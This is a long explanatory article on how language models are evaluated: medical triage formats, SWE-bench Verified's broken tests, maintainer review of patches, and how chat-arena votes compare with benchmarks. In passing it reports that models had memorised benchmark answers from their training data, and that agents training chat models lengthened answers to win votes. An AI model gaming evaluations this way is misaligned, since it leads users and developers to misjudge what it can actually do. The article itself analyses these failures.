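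An early version of the paper concluded that format, "not model capability", caused the failures. The second study overturned much of that conclusion. It tested six leading models on the 60 vignettes that Ramaswamy and colleagues had released, using four formats. For two of the formats, the researchers rewrote each vignette in a patient's words without dropping any facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two LLM judges converted the free-text answers into letters.

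| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Letting the models answer in free text made little difference to overall accuracy when they saw the original wording. Using a patient's wording raised accuracy slightly when the models had to answer with a letter. Combining free-text answers with a patient's wording produced the lowest score, 3.1 points below the original format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now warn that their earlier claim that natural interaction rescues triage is "not supported in general form".

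The last column varies far more, and the free-text answers explain much of that variation. The judges scored every under-triaged answer as C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis, that the patient should check glucose and ketones immediately and see someone that day, and that they should go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they could not check. The judges were instructed to score the main recommendation and not the contingencies, so they often recorded C. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D all 12 times.

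The experiment can't establish that the 50% is a scoring error, because the models produced a new response for each format. A difference between formats may therefore reflect different advice as well as different scoring. Fraile Navarro and colleagues make this point and have softened their title from "not model capability" to "not only model capability". They also tested general models, not ChatGPT Health itself. Given the plainest variant of each of the four emergency vignettes, ChatGPT Health had got one of the four wrong, so the fair comparison for the 16.7% is 25%, not 51.6%.

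One failure hardly depended on format. When the asthma vignette gave only symptoms, the six models chose D in 4 of 12 responses to the original prompt. With the patient's wording, they chose it in 2 of 12 responses when answering with a letter and never when answering in free text. The answer key may be the problem, because the physician who audited a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think D was the right level for the asthma cases. That is one physician's opinion against those of three who worked from guidelines, so it doesn't refute the original label, but 28 of the 33 original errors depend on a contested judgment.

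The size of an error matters too. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, and every miss was again a C. Telling a patient "within 24–48 hours" is much less dangerous than telling them "stay at home", but an under-triage rate counts both equally. *ELICITED* (2026), a triage test in which the model gathers information as it goes, also reports how many levels off each error was, and the models' ranking changes with the size of error counted.

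In the second study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, about 60% of the free-text answers made the advice conditional on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. A single-message test has to score such answers as if the conversation ended there. The researchers propose scripting the patient's replies in advance so that models can ask before they decide. Instructions also matter. When the researchers asked the models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs attention, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, although they ran this only once.

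### Looking inside the models

The format might change how a model processes the case, or only how it then produces an answer. In the follow-up paper from May 2026, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues tried to find out which by using the same 60 vignettes to look inside three open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. With the patient's wording, the smaller of two Gemma 3 models got 71.7% right in free text and 55.0% with a letter. The larger one did better with a letter, getting 81.7% right compared with 71.7% in free text. Qwen3-8B also did better with a letter, but the difference could be due to chance.

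The small model got 14 cases right only in free text. In the multiple-choice version of all 14, it chose B when the answer was C. To test whether it favoured the letter B, the researchers reran every vignette with all 23 other ways of assigning the four letters to the four recommendations. The model did not keep choosing the same letter, and its accuracy rose to 69.8%, so the original order of the options had lowered its score by about 15 points. Shuffling changed the other two models' scores by less than 3 points.

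The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. The medical features they had identified were active while the model read the case but inactive just before it chose a letter. At that point, in the two Gemma models, more than 91% of the direct influence on the letters came from features that responded most strongly to the multiple-choice instructions. The researchers concluded that the strongest signs of the format effect appear when the model selects its answer.

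They also trained a simple classifier to recognise emergencies from a model's internal activity, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.95 or more in both formats when it used activity from the reading stage. When it used activity from the point of answering, its score for letter answers fell to 0.84 in the larger Gemma model and 0.53 in Qwen.

This second result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The answer instructions come after the case, and these models process text from left to right, so the instructions could hardly have affected the reading stage. The fall also occurred with free text (to 0.80 and 0.49), so it is not specific to multiple choice. The change in active features is better evidence, but it is only a correlation. When the researchers suppressed or adjusted features linked to the format in the smaller Gemma model, at most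 2 of its 60 answers changed. The behavioural result is more secure and more useful to a tester. Requiring a letter answer lowers one model's score and raises another's, so no standard correction can convert a multiple-choice score into a free-text one.

### Running code against tests

Software seems easier to mark, because a program can run the answer. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives one of these and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a change to the code, called a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second set already pass and should still pass, to confirm that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch succeeds only if it passes every test.

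In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure of AI coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the scores. Its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

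In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions over details missing from the report. One set of tests failed any patch that did not define a function called `get_annotation`, a name not found in the report. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One report described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. Models often failed these tests even though they had fixed the bug described in the report.

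OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4% rate applies only to this group. It amounts to 82 problems, which means the rate across all 500 is at least 16.4%. A model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

Some models did solve faulty problems, which is a worse sign for the benchmark because it suggests they were trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the report did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a problem's ID, reproduced details of the report and the original fix word for word. The reports and fixes are public, so they end up in training data.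 OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark had been in a model's training data. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Yet the best models had reached 80.3% on its 731 public tasks, more than the roughly 70% that OpenAI considers sound, so some broken tasks are evidently too easy to pass. Human reviewers judged that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass.

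### Asking whether a maintainer would merge it

The maintainers who run an open-source project may refuse to merge a patch (add it to the project's code) even if it passes good tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches to three of the SWE-bench Verified projects, without telling them who had written each one. This is the most direct form of expert judging, in which a finished piece of work succeeds if the expert would accept it. In OpenAI's GDPval, trained reviewers similarly grade whole pieces of professional work.

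Experts can also reject good work. METR's maintainers reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed, some for poor style and others because they broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem.

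METR does not present this as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also looked for the opposite error, good patches that fail the tests, and found it on only 1 of 27 problems. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, possibly because OpenAI had picked out problems that a strong model kept failing. METR's sample was also small, and it counted only patches that a maintainer would merge, which is a higher standard than working code.

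Having maintainers read every patch is slow, so Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had them write down their standards in advance (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task, drawing on projects they run. For every task they listed blockers (faults that would stop them from merging a patch) and lesser criteria such as readability. Some of the checks are ordinary tests. Others check that the patch leaves unrelated files alone, or run the model's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. An LLM judge reads the patch for style. To avoid the `get_annotation` problem, another language model can adapt the tests to the names the patch uses.

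A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. If one patch passes every blocker and meets criteria worth 80% of the weight, and a second fails one blocker but meets every other criterion, their average score is 40%.

This can give zero to a patch that works. In one task, the model had to replace all of a program's warning messages with calls to a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long message and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, but the maintainer had made mixing the two methods a blocker because their output might differ if someone later changed the function. OpenAI's auditors would count a hidden requirement as a fault in the test if a model could not reasonably infer it. Lu and colleagues deliberately include unstated requirements because they expect a good contributor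 to infer them from the surrounding code. So whether a zero is fair depends on how obvious the requirement was.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects than the earlier version and has 43% more blockers, many of which test thoroughness, such as whether a patch fixes a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score of 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Since no patch can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of its attempts must have cleared every blocker. Other models fell much further, with Kimi K3 dropping from 44.2% to 17.7% and SWE-2 going from third to sixth among the eight models Cognition compared. Both versions ask for mergeable patches to real projects, so larger jobs and a stricter standard can change the ranking even within one kind of task.

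FrontierCode's maintainers don't review the models' patches, so the score depends on the quality of the criteria they wrote, and METR's 68% suggests that maintainers often disagree about a finished patch. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't memorise the answers in training, the problem that spoiled SWE-bench Verified. But this also makes it hard for outsiders to carry out the kind of audit that exposed that problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the earlier version "Not enough info".

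## Do the models that win in chat also win on single tasks?

Researchers have several times scored the same models on both chat and tests to see whether chat ratings predict test results, and their findings look contradictory. When models differ widely in quality, the ones voters prefer also tend to do better on tests with an answer key, although the link is much stronger for some tests than for others. Among the best models, which are the ones buyers usually compare, the link can almost disappear.

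### Ten models from one base

The most detailed recent comparison is RSI Arena, the October 2026 experiment in which AI agents trained chat models. Huang and colleagues gave ten agents, each running on a different leading model, the same base model from NVIDIA. Each agent had up to six days and 1,000 hours of processor time to turn it into an assistant, without knowing which benchmarks would be used to test it. The resulting models therefore had the same size and original training, and differed only in what the agents did to the base model.

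Huang and colleagues ran them on 20 benchmarks, four of which concerned safety. Visitors to an AI conference and a public website compared the models' answers blind, and 795 votes counted towards the ratings. To summarise the benchmarks, the researchers measured how far each model had moved from the base model towards NVIDIA's own chat version:

progress = 100 × (model's score − base score) / (NVIDIA chat version's score − base score)

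On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the base model scored 14.6, NVIDIA's version 66.0 and the model trained by GPT-6 Astra 46.0. The model trained by GPT-6 Astra therefore closed 61% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version. A model's overall figure is the median of this percentage over the 12 capability benchmarks on which NVIDIA's version led the base model by more than 10 points.

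Overall progress had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings before style control, so people mostly preferred the models that did better on the benchmarks. The correlations for individual benchmarks varied widely. In the table, the figures for MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench are calculated from the published scores, and the rest are from Huang and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Task | Rank correlation with votes |
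|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat requests, scored by an LLM judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Chat requests, scored by an LLM judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Code for steps of scientific problems | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions | 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 0.26 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.22 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
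| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

The top two are themselves chat-based benchmarks, so their agreement with the votes doesn't help predict performance on a single task. The two coding tests are more informative. A buyer who used the votes to choose a model for "coding" would have done well on SciCode but hardly better than chance on LiveCodeBench. Much of the difference comes from the model trained by Muse Spark 1.3, which was last of the ten on SciCode and first on LiveCodeBench.

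### Best at mathematics, eighth with voters

The same Muse-trained model solved two thirds of the AIME problems, while none of the other nine models solved more than a fifth. But voters ranked it eighth of the ten with style control and ninth without it.

The model had learned from long worked solutions, and its correct AIME answers took a median of 6,475 tokens of reasoning. The benchmark allowed 32,768 tokens per answer, and twice that on a second attempt if a model ran out. The voting site allowed only 2,048 tokens and hid the reasoning. In 8.6% of the model's chat answers, the reasoning used up the limit and the site had to ask for a final answer. Voters were therefore judging different work from what was scored on the benchmark. The long reasoning that won the mathematics test left voters with short or forced replies, and a site with a more generous limit might have ranked the model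 higher.

The longer answer also had a win rate of 72% overall, ranging from 57% when the two lengths were similar to 81% when one answer was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. A model's median answer length predicted its rating before style control slightly better than benchmark progress did, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.73 respectively, though longer answers may well have been better ones.

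AIME was also too hard to separate most of these models, and three of them scored zero. Without the Muse-trained model, the correlation between AIME scores and the votes rises from 0.10 to about 0.45.

### Right answers that earned no marks

A program scores GPQA Diamond by reading the last line of each answer, which must have the form "Answer: X". Huang and colleagues asked 198 questions in eight option orders each, so every model gave 1,584 answers. The model trained by Step 5 Preview left out this line in 1,504 answers and scored 2.3%, while random guessing among four options would score 25%. The Muse-trained model left it out 1,335 times, often because it hadn't finished reasoning, and scored 10.3%.

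On answers that had the line, the Step-trained model was right about 45% of the time, close to the Astra-trained model's overall score. The Muse-trained model was right about 65% of the time, close to NVIDIA's version. These figures probably overstate both models' ability, since the answers they finished properly may have been to easier questions. Still, the official scores are a very poor measure of how much science either model knew.

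These failures strengthened the agreement between GPQA and the votes, even though a person reading a reply doesn't need the answer line. Voters disliked both models, partly for their short replies, and the models' very low GPQA scores happened to match. GPQA's correlation with the votes drops from 0.77 to below 0.2 if the two models' scores are replaced with their accuracy on readable answers, and to 0.64 if both models are left out. Much of the apparent agreement therefore reflected which models finished their answers in the expected form.

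### More training, unrelated gains

In a second stage, each agent received the votes and answers from its own model's comparisons and had three more days to improve the model. Eight of the ten models narrowed their gap to NVIDIA's version in the style-controlled ratings, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Benchmark progress rose by a median of only 2 percentage points. The two changes had a rank correlation of −0.19, so the models that gained most with voters were not the ones that gained most on the benchmarks.

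The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 rating points but only 4 points of benchmark progress. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The Step-trained model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, so one agent's conclusion that length was "the only lever" on votes is too strong.

The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters but lost 18 points of benchmark progress. Its GPQA score fell from 48.3% to 4.7%, mostly because 1,435 answers lacked the answer line, up from 80. Among the answers with the line, it was right about half the time in both stages, so it had probably not forgotten any science. But it had become worse at following exact instructions, and its score on IFBench, which tests that skill, fell from 25.0 to 16.3. Voters might never notice this in a chat reply, but it would quickly cause problems for a company whose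 software reads termination dates from a fixed line.

### How much ten models can establish

With only ten models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The usual approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 0.9 for the overall correlation of 0.73, about 0.8 to 0.99 for WildBench, and about −0.6 to 0.7 for AIME. This is good evidence that WildBench results match these votes more closely than AIME results do, but it isn't enough to establish that success at AIME is unrelated to popularity.

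The correlation of −0.19 from the second stage is even weaker evidence. Its range is about −0.7 to 0.5, and each model's change is the difference between two ratings that are each uncertain by 40 or 50 points either way. The individual cases, such as the MiniMax-trained model's missing lines, are more convincing than the correlation. Each agent also ran only once, on one fairly small base model, and models from different developers may differ in other ways.

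### Votes on code and on speech

Two studies from 2025 found weaker links. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes inside a code editor. An extension showed programmers two models' suggestions for the next piece of code and counted the one they accepted as the winner. The resulting ranking of ten models, based on 11,604 votes, had a rank correlation of 0.62 with Arena's coding ratings and 0.48 with its general ratings. Its correlations with three fixed benchmarks (LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench) were between −0.15 and 0.10.

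Chi and colleagues infer that human feedback captures something the fixed tests miss. That may be true, but the tasks also differed. Most of the suggestions had to fit between existing pieces of code, whereas only 2.6% of Arena's coding requests did, and problems in fixed tests tend to be self-contained. Chat models often filled these gaps badly because they repeated nearby code or got the format wrong. On a separate gap-filling test, a better prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%. Results from an answer-key test of gap-filling might match these votes much better than results from contest problems do.

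The votes also have a weakness, since users took a median of 7 seconds to choose, which is rarely long enough to run the code. With only ten models, 0.62 is just short of statistical significance, so even the better-known half of the result is uncertain.

The study of speech models seems to show a sharper contradiction. In *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*, Li, Held and colleagues (2025) paid 484 people to speak to six systems and vote for the written replies they preferred. They also tested the systems on 20 data sets with known answers. After 7,500 votes, no data set had a rank correlation above 0.49 with the systems' win rates, and the usable data sets together explained only 30% of the variation in people's choices.

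Voters liked the simplest system best. In it, one program transcribes the speech and a small language model, Llama 3 8B, answers the transcript. At least one model that processes sound directly had beaten this system on every kind of task in the single-task tests. But many of those tests concerned a speaker's age, accent or sarcasm, and people mostly asked ordinary questions. Half of the 100 recordings that Li and colleagues sampled were requests for knowledge, such as what a galaxy is, for which a transcript is enough. Of the 100 voters' explanations they read, 31% mentioned the level of detail and only 11% mentioned accuracy.

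Two data sets did help to predict the votes. One tested answering questions about speech, which again needs only a transcript. The other tested guessing the speaker's age, but every system did worse than chance on it, so the connection is probably spurious. With six systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to rule out chance, so it isn't surprising that strong correlations weren't found. Still, the choice of test seems to matter most. A test of accent recognition has little to do with what these users wanted, so there was little reason to expect it to predict their votes.

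### Two rankings in November 2026

Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on text models, which found correlations above 0.8 between Arena and tests such as MMLU. Yet in November 2026, Arena and a leading index of benchmark results ranked some of the best text models in nearly opposite orders.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Many involve long tasks with tools, such as the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, which has a weight of 15%. The index relies much less than Arena on what people like in a chat reply, though it isn't a single-task test and one part, AA-Briefcase, reports ratings like Arena's.

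The Arena ratings below are for 16–22 November and come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Muse Wonder's index score is from the company's article *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36 on the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Claude Fable 5.2's is from the company's page for that model. The reasoning setting, shown in brackets, controls how much effort a model puts into an answer.

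| Model | Arena rank | Arena rating | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1,520 ± 5 (high) | 50 (high) |
| Muse Wonder | 4 | 1,511 ± 6 (max) | 44 (max) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 1,506 ± 6 (high) | 58 (max) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7 | 1,503 ± 9 (max) | 65 (max) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 29 | 1,482 ± 8 (max) | 46 |

Muse Wonder is 8 rating points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Arena but 21 points behind on the index. Unequal effort can't explain this, because the models have the same setting on both lists. Arena voters barely distinguished the two, however. An 8-point lead means Muse Wonder would win about 51 of every 100 votes, and given both margins of error, the true gap could be anywhere from 3 points in Fable's favour to 19 in Muse Wonder's, so their order is uncertain.

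Other pairs are clearer. Gemini 4 Argon's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on Arena is well outside the margins of error, although Opus had a lower setting on Arena than on the index. Muse Wonder is 29 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro on Arena but slightly below it on the index. GPT-6 Astra was second when the current index came out in October but is not in Arena's top ten, even though Arena added it to the text leaderboard in September.

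Index scores are comparable only within one version of the index. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on the version that Artificial Analysis used in September, but the company's *Muse Spark 1.3* page now lists 37 at the same setting because the newer version has harder tests. The scores of 44 and 65 both date from November, after the change.

Arena's narrower leaderboards favour Claude too, so the contrast isn't simply between human judgement and answer keys. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the leaderboard for building websites, which also uses votes, and the leaderboard for longer tasks with tools, which uses signals such as whether users download the resulting files. The top ten models span 81 points on the website leaderboard, compared with 26 on the general one. Users can evidently tell strong models apart when the task is demanding enough. On ordinary chat requests, most of these models may already be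 good enough that users vote by taste.

The two rankings can also agree at the top. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text, code and agent leaderboards in early July, in line with its results at Artificial Analysis.

### Why a high correlation fades among the best

A chat benchmark and a single-task test can correlate above 0.8 across many models and still rank the best few in nearly opposite orders. The reason is range restriction, which would apply even if both scores were free of error.

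Suppose chat ratings and test scores have a correlation r across all models. The variation in test scores then has two parts. A share r² goes along with the chat rating, and the remaining 1 − r² comes from other things, such as skill at the particular task. Now keep only the models with similar chat ratings, so that the spread of their ratings (the standard deviation) is a fraction u of the original. The first part shrinks to u²r², while the second stays the same. The correlation among the remaining models is therefore

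r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.85 and u = 0.2, the top of the fraction is 0.17 and the bottom is √0.306, or 0.553, so the correlation falls to about 0.31. If both scores follow a normal distribution, the model with the higher chat rating also has the higher test score in about 82% of pairs at a correlation of 0.85, but in only 60% at 0.31, compared with 50% by chance.

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter at every level. Real benchmarks fit this only roughly, but the formula still helps explain several of the weak results. Li and colleagues chose the six speech systems that did best on the fixed tests, leaving out some that could hardly follow instructions, and this must have lowered the correlations. In RSI Arena, the standard deviation of the style-controlled ratings fell from 60 points after the first stage to 38 after the second. That change alone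 would reduce the correlation between benchmark progress and those ratings from 0.72 in the first stage to about 0.55. The second-stage correlation was 0.30, and with ten models the rest of the drop could easily be chance.

Arena's top 30 models in November were within 45 points of each other, while the ten RSI Arena models spanned 365 points before style control. But similar chat ratings don't imply similar test scores. In the example with r = 0.85, if the spread of chat ratings shrinks to a fifth, the test scores keep 55% of their original spread. So gaps as large as the one between 44 and 65 are quite possible among models that voters can barely tell apart.

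## Can broad results be broken down to predict performance on one task?

An overall score can hide large differences within mathematics, as it does within contract extraction. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a mathematics benchmark with an overall score of 54% and topic scores from 27% to 74%. Researchers have tried to make narrower predictions from broad results by looking for a few skills that explain many test scores, predicting how people would vote on a particular prompt, and rating what each question requires of a model. These methods can help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but a buyer with one well-defined task can usually get a better answer, more cheaply, by testing a few models on it.

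### Finding a few skills behind many tests

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, scored 60 chat models on 44 public tests, from judging film reviews to answering graduate-level science questions. They then applied factor analysis, a technique that psychologists developed to study human abilities. Scores on some tests tend to rise and fall together, and factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that would explain why. It approximates each model's score on each task as

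score = (skill 1 × loading 1) + (skill 2 × loading 2) + … + remainder

A skill is a property of the model, and a loading measures how strongly scores on a task depend on that skill. The table below uses invented numbers for two models and two skills. Model A has 1.5 for reading and 0.5 for precision, and model B has the reverse. Scores are in standard deviations from the average model.

| Task | Reading loading | Precision loading | Model A | Model B |
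|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Arithmetic | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Contract dates | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

The two models have the same average on summaries and arithmetic, so an overall score from those tests wouldn't distinguish them. But finding contract dates depends more on precision, and B should score 0.3 standard deviations higher on it. The real scores would differ from these predictions by the part of performance that is specific to each task.

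In a real analysis, the program receives only the scores and estimates the skills and loadings together, choosing the values that best reproduce the correlations between tests. Maimon and colleagues settled on eight skills, and only then used language models to suggest names for them, based on the tests with the highest loadings.

These names can mislead a buyer. The analysis put Contract-NLI, which tests whether a contract supports a given statement, under "general language understanding", along with a test of paraphrases in news stories. It put LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, mainly under "expert knowledge", with a loading of only 0.50. So it found no single legal skill that a law firm could look up. Some of the skills are also only weakly tied to the tests. The test that best fits "social and ethical judgment" has a loading of 0.38, so the skill accounts for about 14% of the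 variation in that test's scores.

### Which skills go with Arena ratings?

Maimon and colleagues describe two models with almost the same Arena rating, 1,322 and 1,316, but very different skill profiles. To find out which skills voters reward, they compared the profiles with Arena ratings for the 13 models in both data sets. General language understanding had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the ratings, expert knowledge 0.65, graduate-level reasoning 0.29, and precision 0.12. The skill behind tests of formal inference and social bias had a correlation of −0.81, perhaps because models that do well on those tests give cautious, rigid answers.

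They explain the weak results by suggesting that voters respond to fluency and apparent confidence, and tend to overlook qualities that take careful checking. This is plausible, but 13 models are too few to establish it. The 95% range is roughly −0.5 to 0.6 for precision and 0.2 to 0.9 for general understanding, so the two might not differ. GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test that belongs to the precision skill, correlates strongly with Arena ratings on its own. The method also defines the skills as uncorrelated across the 60 models. "Precision" therefore covers only what the general skills don't account for, and much of the performance of a model that is good at everything is attributed to those other skills.

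Jung and colleagues provide better evidence about voters. They looked at Arena votes on mathematical questions with a definite answer, used two language models to mark the replies, and kept the 2,143 comparisons where both models gave the same marks. When only one of the two replies was right, people picked it 74% of the time. If voters who missed the error chose at random, about half of all voters must have noticed it, or somewhat more if some of the other votes were ties. Voters therefore reward correct answers, but far from reliably, and mathematics may be easier to check than a date on page 40 of a contract. When both replies were right, people still picked a winner 56% of the time.

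The skills also did not predict overall Arena ratings better than simpler measures. The average of a model's eight skill scores had a correlation of 0.73 with its rating, compared with about 0.86 for the plain average of its test scores. One test, which requires combining facts from two Wikipedia articles, had a correlation of 0.97, although that figure is inflated because the test was chosen as the best of 44 using only 13 models.

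### Filling in the missing scores

Factor analysis is more useful for reducing the amount of testing. If eight skills explain most of the differences between models, a tester can run a new model on a few tests, estimate its skills and calculate its scores on the others. Maimon and colleagues tried this with 20 models, leaving each out of the analysis in turn and using 12 tests. The mean squared error was 0.095, compared with about 1 for predicting the average score for every model, so a typical prediction missed by about 0.3 standard deviations.

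The same calculation can also predict results on a new task. The tester runs 12 varied models on the task, estimates its loadings from their scores and predicts the scores of the other 48 models. On tasks that resembled the rest of the collection, the average error was below 0.20 and the correlation between predicted and real scores was above 0.85. Errors were higher on unusual tasks, such as answering questions about artificial stories built from simple rules. Buyers are also least likely to find an existing test for unusual tasks. Another limitation is that twelve scores are not much evidence for estimating eight loadings.

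The skills also fit newer models less well. When Maimon and colleagues fitted the skills to 48 earlier models and applied them to newer ones, the error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42, a typical miss of about 0.6 standard deviations. In an earlier test, removing a random 30% of the models hardly changed the skills. But random removal leaves a similar mix of models, so the test on newer models is more relevant to someone choosing among this year's releases.

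Some critics think the problem lies in factor analysis itself. The ADeLe Team, the researchers behind a rival approach, point out in a 2026 explainer that earlier factor analyses found different numbers of factors (three, one and two). Factor analysis also misses any ability that every model in the sample has, or that none of them has, because such an ability causes no variation in the scores. This matters much more for language models, whose abilities can change a great deal within a year, than for humans, whose abilities change slowly.

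### Predicting the vote on each prompt

Votes can also be broken down by task, most simply by counting only those on similar requests. Jung and colleagues sorted their Arena prompts into 400 narrow topics and grouped these into 53 categories. In some categories, such as home maintenance, the ranking of models had a correlation above 0.93 with the overall ranking, but in data processing and analysis the correlation was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics.

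Researchers built an interface that lets people choose the categories they care about, weight each one and see the resulting ranking. Users can also read the prompts in a category to check whether it matches their own work. The researchers studied how ten practitioners explored the rankings, but not whether the models they chose performed better afterwards.

Narrow categories get few votes on Arena. Requests about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up 0.6% of its prompts. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, which would mean collecting up to about a million votes across all categories. A ranking for one kind of SQL query would require even more.

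Frick and colleagues solve this by training a language model to predict the votes. Its input is the prompt, without the two answers, and it outputs a number for each chat model on the leaderboard. These numbers are Bradley-Terry coefficients like those behind Arena ratings, but they apply only to that prompt. If model A's coefficient is 0.4 higher than model B's, A should win 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60%, of the votes between them. To build the predictors, the researchers started from small chat models, replaced the part that chooses the next word with one that outputs 130 coefficients, and trained them on up to 1.5 million Arena votes.

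The predictor was tested on 41,507 comparisons kept out of its training data, involving 34 well-used models. It was scored on how much probability it gave to the votes people actually cast. It improved on the ordinary leaderboard by several times as much as the leaderboard improved on a coin toss, partly because an overall rating is of little help in predicting a single vote.

For a group of prompts, the method combines the individual predictions into one ranking. In Frick and colleagues' tests on Chinese and mathematical prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to get close to the ranking based on real votes. A company could enter 200 of its own requests and get a ranking without having the answers to any of them.

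Like AutoEval, though, this method predicts preference, not correctness. One version uses some information that ordinary ratings leave out, by treating "both are bad" as a separate outcome that becomes less likely as the two models' coefficients rise. A high coefficient then suggests that a model usually gives acceptable answers, as well as better answers than its rivals. But voters still judge whether an answer is acceptable based on what they notice.

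Frick and colleagues also used the method as a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted coefficient. On Arena in January 2025, their best router had a rating of 1,389, 25 points above the best single model it could choose from, so it should win about 54% of votes against that model. On LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, the largest version of the router scored 59.3%, against 59.2% for the best single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That difference is too small to be meaningful on a test of this size. The router scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on following instructions (75.8% to 72.3%) but lower on reasoning (50.0% to 54.7%).

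The LiveBench result is still mildly encouraging. ChatGPT-4o, which Frick and colleagues list among the top models of the time, scored only 49.4%. Choosing a model for each question by predicted votes therefore worked much better than always using ChatGPT-4o, but it gave no clear advantage to someone who already knew which model was most accurate.

### Matching abilities to demands

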